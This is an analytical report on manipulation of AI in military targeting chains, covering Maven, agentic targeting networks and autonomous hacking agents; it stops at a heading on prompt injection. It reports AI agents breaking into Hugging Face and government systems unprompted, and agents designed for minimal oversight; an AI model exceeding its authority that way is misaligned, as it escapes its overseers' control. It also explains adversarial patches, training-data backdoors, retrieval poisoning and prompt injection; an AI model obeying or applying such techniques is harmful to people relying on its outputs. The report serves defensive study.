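# Manipulation of AI systems in military decision chains, and the case for human authorisation

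## How military decisions are made and where AI takes part

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in most stages of military decision-making, from sorting drone footage to ranking targets and proposing how to strike them. At each stage, an adversary could use false data or hidden instructions to make an AI system produce a result that triggers an action nobody in authority intended. Armed forces commonly respond to this concern by saying that a person approves the action. How much protection that person provides depends a good deal on their place in the process and the information they see.

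A decision chain is the series of steps from collecting information to carrying out an order, including the people and systems at each step. It operates within command and control. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) follows the US Department of Defense in defining command and control as a designated commander's exercise of authority over the forces carrying out a mission. An action is unauthorised if no person with the authority to order it approved it, or if such a person approved it only because they were deceived. Power and water utilities have a similar chain, in which software suggests a response to sensor readings and an operator opens a breaker or closes a valve.

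### One strike, from sensor to order

Commanders do only a small part of the work in the targeting cycle. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. They therefore shape much of a strike before the officer who will approve it sees any of the material.

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, is a recent example of a military decision chain that includes AI. The main software was the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It incorporated Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language).

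In the first step, collection, satellites, drones, radar receivers and intercepted communications pick up traces of the battery, and Maven merges them into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video by 2019, and before Maven people had to go through such footage by hand.

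During analysis, software marks shapes in the imagery that resemble a launcher, and a language model filters and summarises written reports and transcripts. Some officials claim to have produced intelligence reports that "no human hands" have touched, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026). If that is accurate, a reader later in the decision chain may be the first person to examine the material.

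Nomination puts the battery on a list of proposed targets. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing unnamed sources in the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets during preparations for the war, with exact coordinates and a ranking by importance. Commanders can also ask for lists by category, such as radar stations or senior officers. The software then proposes the best-placed unit for the strike, the munition and the direction of attack.

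Legal and command review comes next. A legal adviser considers whether the battery is a lawful target and whether the likely civilian harm would be excessive, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues include judging the lawfulness of potential targets and estimating civilian damage among the tasks that AI software can assist with, but this does not show that US forces used Maven for those tasks in Iran. Review is the natural place for an authorisation gate, where an action cannot go ahead until a person with the authority to approve it does so. Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike order goes out, though Klare reports analysts' concern that they have less and less time to do so.

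In the execution stage, the order goes to the unit that will fire. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders could now identify a target, choose a course of action and start it from one system, where they had previously consulted eight or nine. Using one system saves time, but it also removes handovers at which a second team, working with different software, might have noticed a wrong coordinate.

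The last step in the cycle is assessment, when analysts try to determine whether the strike destroyed the battery. Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A false damage report can therefore affect the next round of strikes as well as the record of the last one.

### Classifiers, decision support, agents and autonomous weapons

Public discussion tends to conflate four kinds of system that an adversary would have to attack in different ways. The simplest is the image classifier. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, and it then labels new pictures as, for example, a truck, a launcher or a building. Thousands of people helped label and prepare the data for the original Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to automate the search through drone video. A classifier's label has no effect until a person or another program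 uses it.

A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets or plans, but does not act on them itself. Armies have had such tools for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules, such as calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always give the same output for the same input. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from data. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by function into those that describe what is known, predict what may happen, or prescribe what to do. The Maven Smart System does some of each, and includes image classifiers and a language model. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that calling these systems "support" assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in some cases it appears to weaken it.

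An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software tools. The generic design described by Richard and colleagues has a model that interprets and chooses, a control loop that breaks the task into pieces, a memory that can persist between sessions, a set of tools, and often other agents to which the first agent delegates work. In one of their scenarios, an agent in a naval task group maintains the shared picture of surrounding ships and aircraft, chooses which radar, sonar or allied network to query next, and passes the result from one watch to the next. The agent has no weapon, but its choice of sources partly determines what the commander will know. Richard and colleagues treat this as a transfer of decision rights that may happen without anyone explicitly deciding to make it. A false entry in the agent's memory could also persist into later watches.

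Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations have concentrated on these weapons, and the Pentagon has a dedicated policy for them, Directive 3000.09. Nadibaidze and colleagues think this focus is too narrow, since decision-support software may already influence more uses of force than autonomous weapons do. They are probably right where manipulation is concerned. A weapon that picks its own target gives an attacker a direct route to a physical effect, but decision-support systems inform the use of many ordinary weapons, and a corrupted recommendation can be carried out under the authority of the officer who accepts it.

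### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's action. A person is in the loop when the system needs their approval to act. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself but they watch it and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. The second arrangement is the least stable, because a supervisor with only two seconds to use a veto is out of the loop in practice.

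Each of these positions describes a single step, so one chain can contain all of them. For example, an officer may have to approve each strike while an agent earlier in the chain chooses its sources unsupervised. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of human involvement, and describe the risk of people becoming "rubber stamps".

US Army Cyber Command may use the phrase "human in the loop" for more than one arrangement. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said on 12 October 2026 that all work by its AI agents currently has a human in the loop, and that the command widens their autonomy step by step as they prove themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also said that the agents check in with the human team daily, but a daily check of finished work is looser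 than approval before each action.

A week later, Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) disclosed documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, the same command's programme to hack adversaries with autonomous agents. The agents are meant to find targets on a network, copy themselves to other devices and then erase themselves. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) quotes the project page's requirement that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators could set initial triggers for what to attack and where, but the agents would report back as little as possible. It is hard to see how anyone could stay on the loop with so little communication. Experts told Biddle that such agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to their targets. It is not known whether a working tool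 exists.

### The scale of use in 2026

The figure officials cite most often comes from the Iran war. Klare reports that, by a White House accounting of 8 April 2026, more than 13,000 targets were struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. That averages roughly 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a consistent estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. About 1,000 were struck on the first day.

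The White House number is a count of targets struck, and AI did not necessarily choose them. Stanley claimed only that Maven helped the military strike them. The total also does not show how many of the software's proposals officers rejected, which would be more useful for judging the review. The first day's pace averages one target every 86 seconds, but planners had worked on target lists before the war, so the average is little evidence of how long anyone spent on each target.

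Maven has spread quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official. A March 2026 memo directed the department to make Maven a program of record, an established programme with lasting funding, by the end of the fiscal year. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. The government barred Anthropic, whose language model Maven used, after the company refused to let the military use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then turned to OpenAI and other suppliers.

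Nearly nine months into the war, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that, according to former officials, the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of those officials, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Using software this way puts pressure on the review step, which can handle more targets only if the military adds reviewers or they spend less time on each target.

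GenAI.mil is a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, launched it in December 2025 and announced in February 2026 that it had passed one million unique users (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Around the start of July, Cameron Stanley reported 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom-built agents (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). The newest figure, reported on 24 September, is more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). These figures show growth but can't be used to calculate its rate, because totals since launch and users in a single week are different measures.

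Most of this use is probably routine. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the military applies AI largely to maintenance, logistics and moving supplies. But support work and combat overlap. Decisions about transport and staffing affect which operations are possible, and a Pentagon task force builds agents inside units on both GenAI.mil and Maven. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, developed with the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

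The third deployment uses agents directly in targeting. On 25 June 2026 the department announced Agent Network, a project with its Pacific, Southern and European commands and with Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as key contractors. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, and that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The department's AI office, the CDAO, describes the project more broadly, as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it. The two descriptions are compatible if a person orders each strike and agents handle the steps around the order, but they leave open how much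 the agents may do between human decisions.

The release promises rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, doubt that established methods can support such promises for agents, because an agent that keeps a memory and acquires new tools is no longer quite the system that the testers examined. An intelligence security official outside the programme said that tracking how every agent performs is difficult and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 projects did not know whether anyone would continuously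 monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but manipulation of an unmonitored system could go unnoticed for some time.

### Error, manipulation and overreach

An unauthorised action involving AI can have three causes: the system makes an error, an adversary manipulates it, or an agent exceeds its instructions without being prompted to. This report is about manipulation and uses the other two as evidence about it.

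Errors can also occur without enemy interference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Old or missing data can also cause errors. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. Klare calls AI's part in the strike unclear. According to the preliminary military assessment, as he relates it, the school entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials, however, told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. On either account, a wrong record seems to have passed through nomination,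 review and execution without anyone stopping it.

If an adversary had altered the record on purpose, the officers reviewing the target would have seen the same map and had the same reasons to approve it. Accidents of this kind are therefore good evidence of how far a false entry can travel through the decision chain, but much weaker evidence of how easily an adversary could insert one.

Until recently, overreach was only a theoretical concern. Help Net Security reports that over a few months in 2026, AI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into Australian government computers, in both cases without being told to attack. These incidents show what agents can reach with the tools and access they have. An adversary who took control of a similar agent could use similar tools and access.

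The three causes can be difficult to tell apart afterwards, because each may leave the same wrong output and the same approval. They differ in how well past performance predicts the next failure. A test in which a classifier gets one image in a hundred wrong gives a fair idea of its error rate on similar images, but very little idea of how it will perform when an opponent chooses the image.

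## False data: deceived sensors, planted reports and poisoned training sets

An adversary can mislead a military AI system while it is in use by altering what its sensors record or planting reports for it to collect. An adversary can also corrupt the data used to train it. Researchers have repeatedly done both in the laboratory. Public evidence from the field is much scarcer, and it suggests that some of the most-studied attacks are harder to carry out than older forms of deception.

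### How a small change can alter a label

Let f be an image classifier and x an image, represented as a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The classifier's label for the image is f(x). An adversarial example is an altered image, x + δ, for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the set of changes to the pixels, ‖δ‖ measures their size, and ε is the limit on that size, which researchers usually set low enough that a person would not notice the changes. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. For example, an attacker could hide a launcher by making the system label it as a lorry, or could get a lorry bombed by having it labelled as a launcher.

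Small changes to an image can have a large effect because it has so many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "launcher" if the total is above zero. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker shifts each value by 0.01 in the harmful direction, each shift changes the total by only 0.001, but together they change it by about 3. Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker can likewise calculate which way to push each pixel. The Belfer Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, distinguished such attacks, which exploit limits of the learning algorithms themselves, from ordinary hacking, which usually exploits mistakes in code.

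An attacker can fool a model without having a copy of it, although having one helps. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier that labelled 73 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Attacks that used full knowledge of its parameters reduced its accuracy to 8 percent. The researchers then pretended to know neither its design nor its training data, and designed altered images using a substitute model they had built. These images still reduced the original classifier's accuracy to 18 percent, so secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The images were tiny and the researchers could alter every pixel, so results for real surveillance systems may be quite different.

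### Field tests from 2022 to 2026

An attacker in the field can rarely alter pixels directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy who had broken into the network carrying the images could use that access for more destructive attacks. They therefore tested adversarial patches, which are printed patterns meant to disrupt a detector. A patch covers only part of the scene but is easy for a person to notice, so the perturbation δ is limited in area but not in strength.

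The team drove a Jeep around a property in California's Mojave desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with patches on the vehicle and on the ground along its route. Patches inserted digitally into existing images had cut detection rates almost to zero, but the printed patches were far less effective. They disrupted the models at about 100 feet, but above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The same team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), goes further and calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". The two accounts differ less than this suggests, because in the RAND report's examples from 100 feet, the patches led the models to mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one, and an analyst would still have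 seen that something was there.

Zhang and colleagues think a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft and satellites often operate. They also calculate that a patch that fooled a detector in 99 percent of video frames would still leave a moving vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds, the time a normal camera takes to record a hundred frames. But this assumes that failures in successive frames are unrelated. The same patch in the same light would probably fool a detector for long runs of frames, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer at a time.

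The RAND work is almost four years old, and the researchers did not try to make it exhaustive. They used one common type of detector, had not optimised it for the desert, and assessed some of the results only qualitatively. More importantly, they studied only attempts to hide a target and left decoys to future work. Hiding a launcher leads to a missed strike. To cause an unauthorised strike, an adversary more often needs the system to report a target that is not there or to mistake a civilian or friendly object for an enemy one, and RAND's reassuring result does not cover those errors.

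Attackers have done somewhat better in newer tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and put it on a vehicle's roof. In aerial images, the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present dropped to between 20 and 34 percent of its usual level. Strips laid around the vehicle worked best in simulation, cutting confidence by up to 86 percent, but the roof patch was more effective once printed. Woo and Lee gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, which was a 2018 design. A lower confidence score also does not always mean that the detector misses the vehicle.

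An enemy is unlikely to have the exact model that a military uses, so it matters whether an attack designed against one model works on others. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that clothing patterns designed to defeat one person-detection model also defeated seven others, with success scores ranging from 40 to 96 percent. The paper also reports that the effect held up across changes in pose, angle and distance when a drone filmed a person wearing the patterns printed on a shirt and trousers.

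None of these teams attacked a fielded military system. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, writes in its *SABER* programme description that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield AI remain largely unknown. RAND was less cautious, concluding that the attacks pose less risk than academic research implies. DARPA's view is probably the better one for 2026, since RAND tested a few detectors against one vehicle and the newer results show that small patches can work at shorter distances.

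### Decoys, false signals and planted reports

Armies' older methods of deception may still be more useful than attacks designed for AI. In RAND's experiments with intercepted speech, a speaker-recognition program correctly identified 82 percent of clean recordings. A mathematically designed adversarial attack reduced this to 70 percent, but lowering the sampling rate of the recordings reduced it to 32 percent. The researchers also used a designed attack to alter a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that a transcription program produced "continue forward", with no difference that a listener could hear. The alteration stopped working once they played the recording into a microphone and transmitted it by radio.

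Zhang and colleagues also studied synthetic aperture radar, which builds up an image from radar echoes and works at night. In simulation, they added the echo of a one-foot metal reflector to images of vehicles. The detector's average precision, a combined measure of finding and identifying objects, fell from 57 to 32 percent. The score recovered to 56 percent after they retrained the detector on such images, so a defender who notices the trick can counter it quickly. They add that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle because bright spots on radar attract attention. That attention would help someone building a decoy.

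A good decoy resembles its target closely enough to deceive an analyst as well as a classifier, so a person who checks the same image may do no better than the software. Signal spoofing can have a similar effect. An enemy can broadcast counterfeit satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position, or send false identity and location messages in the name of a ship. Zhang and colleagues note that some transmitters can insert false information anywhere in a radar image, if the enemy tracks the radar very accurately. They did not test such transmitters because the technique exploits how radar works and would deceive people and AI alike, which is a reason for anyone worried about an unauthorised strike to take it more seriously.

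An adversary can plant a report without going near a sensor. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have an incentive to mix secret intelligence with commercial and open-source information. An adversary could publish a forged shipping document, or a generated photograph of a launcher beside a school, for a collection system to find. If several websites copied the claim, the software might count each copy as independent confirmation.

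Homeland Security News Wire also reports that the US military nearly put an armed party aboard a Chinese commercial ship. An AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources had led analysts to believe, apparently wrongly, that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. This may have been an honest mistake rather than the result of deliberate deception.

### The arithmetic of combining sensors

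Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, since a printed patch that confuses a camera will not fool a radar. The benefit depends on how independently the sensors fail. If an enemy has a 30 percent chance of fooling each of three sensors and the failures are independent, the chance of fooling all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If a single deception affects all three, the chance can be as high as 30 percent, in which case the second and third sensors add no protection.

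Even a little dependence between sensors makes it much more likely that all of them will be fooled. If each of three sensors has a 30 percent chance of being fooled, and they succeed or fail together in a fifth of cases and independently in the rest, the probability of fooling all three is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 8.2 percent. This is about three times the 2.7 percent for fully independent sensors.

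The designers must also decide how many sensors have to agree before the system declares a target. The table assumes independent sensors, each with a 30 percent chance of missing a real target and a 30 percent chance of accepting a decoy.

| Sensors that must report a target | Real target missed | Decoy accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| At least two | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three | 65.7% | 2.7% |

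A system that needs only one report will rarely miss a launcher, but an enemy can easily deceive it. The choice of rule depends on which error the commander fears more, and a force under missile attack may well choose the one-report rule. If one deception affects all three sensors in the same way, every figure in the table becomes 30 percent and the choice of rule no longer helps.

Most research on deceiving several sensors at once concerns self-driving cars. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a false camera image and a cluster of false lidar points in the same place, so that a program comparing the two would find that they agreed. Khan inserted the false data into the sensor feeds and did not build the equipment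 a real attacker would need. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, also proposes combining false camera and lidar data, and warns that the growing reliance on combined sensors creates new weaknesses in the logic that merges their data.

Sensors can also fail together without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues examine a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movement each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems keep a continuous history of each object instead of simply counting votes.

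Cars carry their sensors close together and use them at short range, so these findings may not apply to satellites and radio intercepts. But a full-size decoy with a metal surface, a heater and a radio transmitter can still deceive cameras, radar, infrared sensors and signals collection at once, because it physically resembles the target in all of these respects. A second kind of sensor is a good defence against a patch, which exploits the peculiarities of one model, but extra sensors are much less useful against a well-made decoy.

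### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Data poisoning may take place months or years before it has any effect. The adversary plants false or crafted material in a model's training data, and the model still has the resulting error when it is deployed. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, gives the example of a model that misidentifies friendly forces as hostile. With image classifiers, the adversary can corrupt either the pictures or their labels. A labelling workforce of thousands, like the one behind Project Maven, offers many points of entry.

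A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a mark painted on a vehicle or a phrase in a document. The trigger makes a poisoned model produce whatever output the attacker chose. On nearly all ordinary inputs, the model behaves as its developers intended, so it can pass ordinary tests.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls this intractable. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields a trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 32 years to test at a thousand phrases a second. The National Academies instead recommend making poisoning difficult and monitoring deployed systems for degraded performance. Monitoring would reveal an attack that made a model worse in general, but a backdoor causes no degradation until the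 attacker uses it.

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of adversaries' AI systems. It is not evidence that any state has done this, but a military that considers poisoning useful should expect its opponents to consider it too.

### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In the largest experiment of its kind to date, they trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes,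 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each document paired a trigger phrase with random text.

With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their data, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. A hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor.

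The behaviour was close to harmless. Gibberish is easy to spot, and an analyst who received it would probably stop relying on the system. At worst, an enemy who knew the trigger could disable a tool at a bad moment. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. A backdoor that quietly moved one kind of building up a target list would be far more dangerous. Souly and colleagues raise but do not answer how many documents that would take, and whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The models were also much smaller than today's leading commercial ones.

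Another of their experiments is more worrying for military users. The team fine-tuned an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on additional data that included planted examples. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present but still refused them otherwise. Success again depended on the number of planted examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A contractor would use fine-tuning to adapt a commercial model to military work, with datasets that are smaller and more specialised than the public web. Developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how practical this route is.

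### Document stores that a model consults

A model can take in false material without any training at all. Many language-model systems search a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, gives a formal definition of poisoning such a store. Let K be the store and q a question on which the attacker wants the system to go wrong. The attacker adds an entry k* for which

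k* ∈ Retrieve(K ∪ {k*}, q)

A search on the chosen question q now returns the planted entry, which corrupts the answer. The attacker needs the entry to turn up only for q, so the system can answer other questions normally. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so testing the model on its own will not detect it. The planted entry may also contain text that the model treats as a command, in which case the attack is a form of prompt injection.

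When agents share a store, an agent that has relied on the planted entry may write new entries based on it, and other agents may read these as further evidence. Ge describes this as a feedback loop that could spread from agent to agent. In the naval scenario where an agent passes the shared picture from one watch to the next, a false contact could have several supporting entries before an officer looked at it.

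Ge also tested a defence in which a second language model judges each action an agent proposes. Five such judges blocked 93 to 98.5 percent of malicious actions caused by prompt injection or poisoned stores. But if only one action in a hundred were malicious, more than three quarters of the blocks issued by the best locally run judge would be false alarms, which staff would have to investigate. Ge's simulated attackers also did not try to adapt to the judge.

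The judge has a further weakness specific to decision support. It checks whether an action fits the agent's task, not whether the underlying facts are true. If an officer asks an agent for a list of targets and the list contains a false coordinate from a planted report, the agent has stayed within its task, so the judge's check would not catch the error.

### Models from outside suppliers

Armed forces buy or download most of their large models. They therefore depend on the supplier's training data, contractors, software and hardware, and can usually inspect little of this. When the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI and other suppliers, it took on new dependencies in the middle of a war. An adversary could try to corrupt a supplier's data, or publish a useful free model with a backdoor and wait for a contractor to build on it.

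Simpler attacks may be more likely. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reviews weaknesses in models, data, software and hardware, and finds that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically designed ones, if the attacker has access. An intruder who can replace a model file or edit a target database has little need to plant 250 documents. This supports RAND's argument that academic research exaggerates the importance of adversarial examples, but a commander would act on the same false output whichever kind of attack produced it.

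### Do classified networks keep false data out?

Defenders of military AI can argue that the most important systems run on classified networks that outsiders cannot reach. This isolation gives partial protection, because it makes it harder for an attacker to alter images in transit, replace a model or add a document to an internal store. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real system and has fewer ways to deliver a trigger to a backdoored model.

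But much false data would enter by legitimate routes. A commercial language model is trained on the public web before it is installed on a classified network. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia text used in training data. Armed forces deliberately import commercial imagery and open-source reports because their systems work better with them. Even a secret satellite photographs whatever the enemy chooses to leave in the open, including inflatable decoy launchers.

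Classification could even make the problem slightly worse, because staff may give more credit to a report that reaches them on a secret network, even if it began as an anonymous post. Isolation therefore protects a system much better against intruders than against deception, and officers who assume that a classified system contains no false data may check its outputs less carefully than they should.

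### Provenance, robustness and testing

A provenance record shows where an item of data came from, who has handled it and what they changed. A cryptographic signature can reveal any later tampering with the record. With good records, an analyst can discover that three apparently separate reports all derive from one post, and developers can remove everything that came from a source they no longer trust. The main limitation is that these records do not show whether the data is true. A genuine photograph of a decoy would have a valid record, and so, presumably, would the outdated US intelligence map that did not show the school in Minab.

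Developers can also make the model itself harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues suggest analysing each image at several scales, because a patch designed for one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. Some of the other defences they tried had drawbacks. Scrambling the pixels before analysis made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 20 percent. Keeping spare models in case an enemy stole one meant dividing the training data among them. Under attack, three models each trained on a third of the data were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all of it.

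Responding quickly to an attack may be as important as resisting it. Zhang and colleagues expect that once a defender has identified an attack, a countermeasure will take days or weeks to develop and a software update will take hours. They do not estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck and how often the system is spot-checked. A successful deception may look like an ordinary malfunction or show no visible sign. In a campaign that strikes several hundred targets a day, the delay before anyone notices could matter more than the time it takes to fix the model.

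DARPA is trying to fill the gap in field evidence through its SABER programme. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says researchers know of various ways to attack AI but have not fully explored how an adversary could combine them to cause real harm in battle. SABER will pay for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI systems under realistic conditions over 24 months. According to AFCEA, a defence electronics association, the programme starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months that include four exercises and repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

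The work is still at an early stage. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so the full results may not arrive until 2028. SABER covers autonomous ground and aerial systems, so it should produce better evidence about deceived sensors on vehicles than about planted reports in decision-support software such as Maven, which the military already uses on a much larger scale.

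## Hidden instructions: prompt injection

A forged shipping document misleads an intelligence system by making a false claim. If a language model reads the document, the forger can also use prompt injection, which means including text that the model treats as an instruction. This is a separate danger from false data because one planted passage can change how the model handles all the other material it is given.

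### Why a model cannot keep orders and data apart

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When an analyst asks an assistant to summarise a file, software joins the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the text of the file into one sequence. The model then repeatedly estimates

P(next token | all tokens so far)

and adds a likely token to the end. Developers put markers around the different parts and train the model to give some of them more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and they go through the same calculation as everything else. An order inside the file can therefore affect the output in much the same way as an order from the analyst.

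In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained how prompt injection differs from an ordinary software flaw. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website takes whatever a visitor types in a box marked "name" and inserts it into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to copy or change every record. Programmers can remove this flaw with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets that text as a command.

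Language models have no equivalent repair, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A patch to a database blocks the attack every time, but retraining a model only makes it less likely to comply. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually fix such programs, but he thinks that with language models they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

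This is partly a prediction. David C says only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be properly solved, and someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. But in July 2026, developers still had no way to enforce that boundary and were building guardrails to limit the damage, according to Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026).

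Military documents can mislead a model even without an attacker. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, warns that a model may confuse simple directives in documents such as standard operating procedures with instructions to itself. Armed forces produce many such documents. Deleting every sentence that gives an order would be a poor remedy, since the orders in a captured document may be what the analyst wants to know about.

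### Direct and indirect injection

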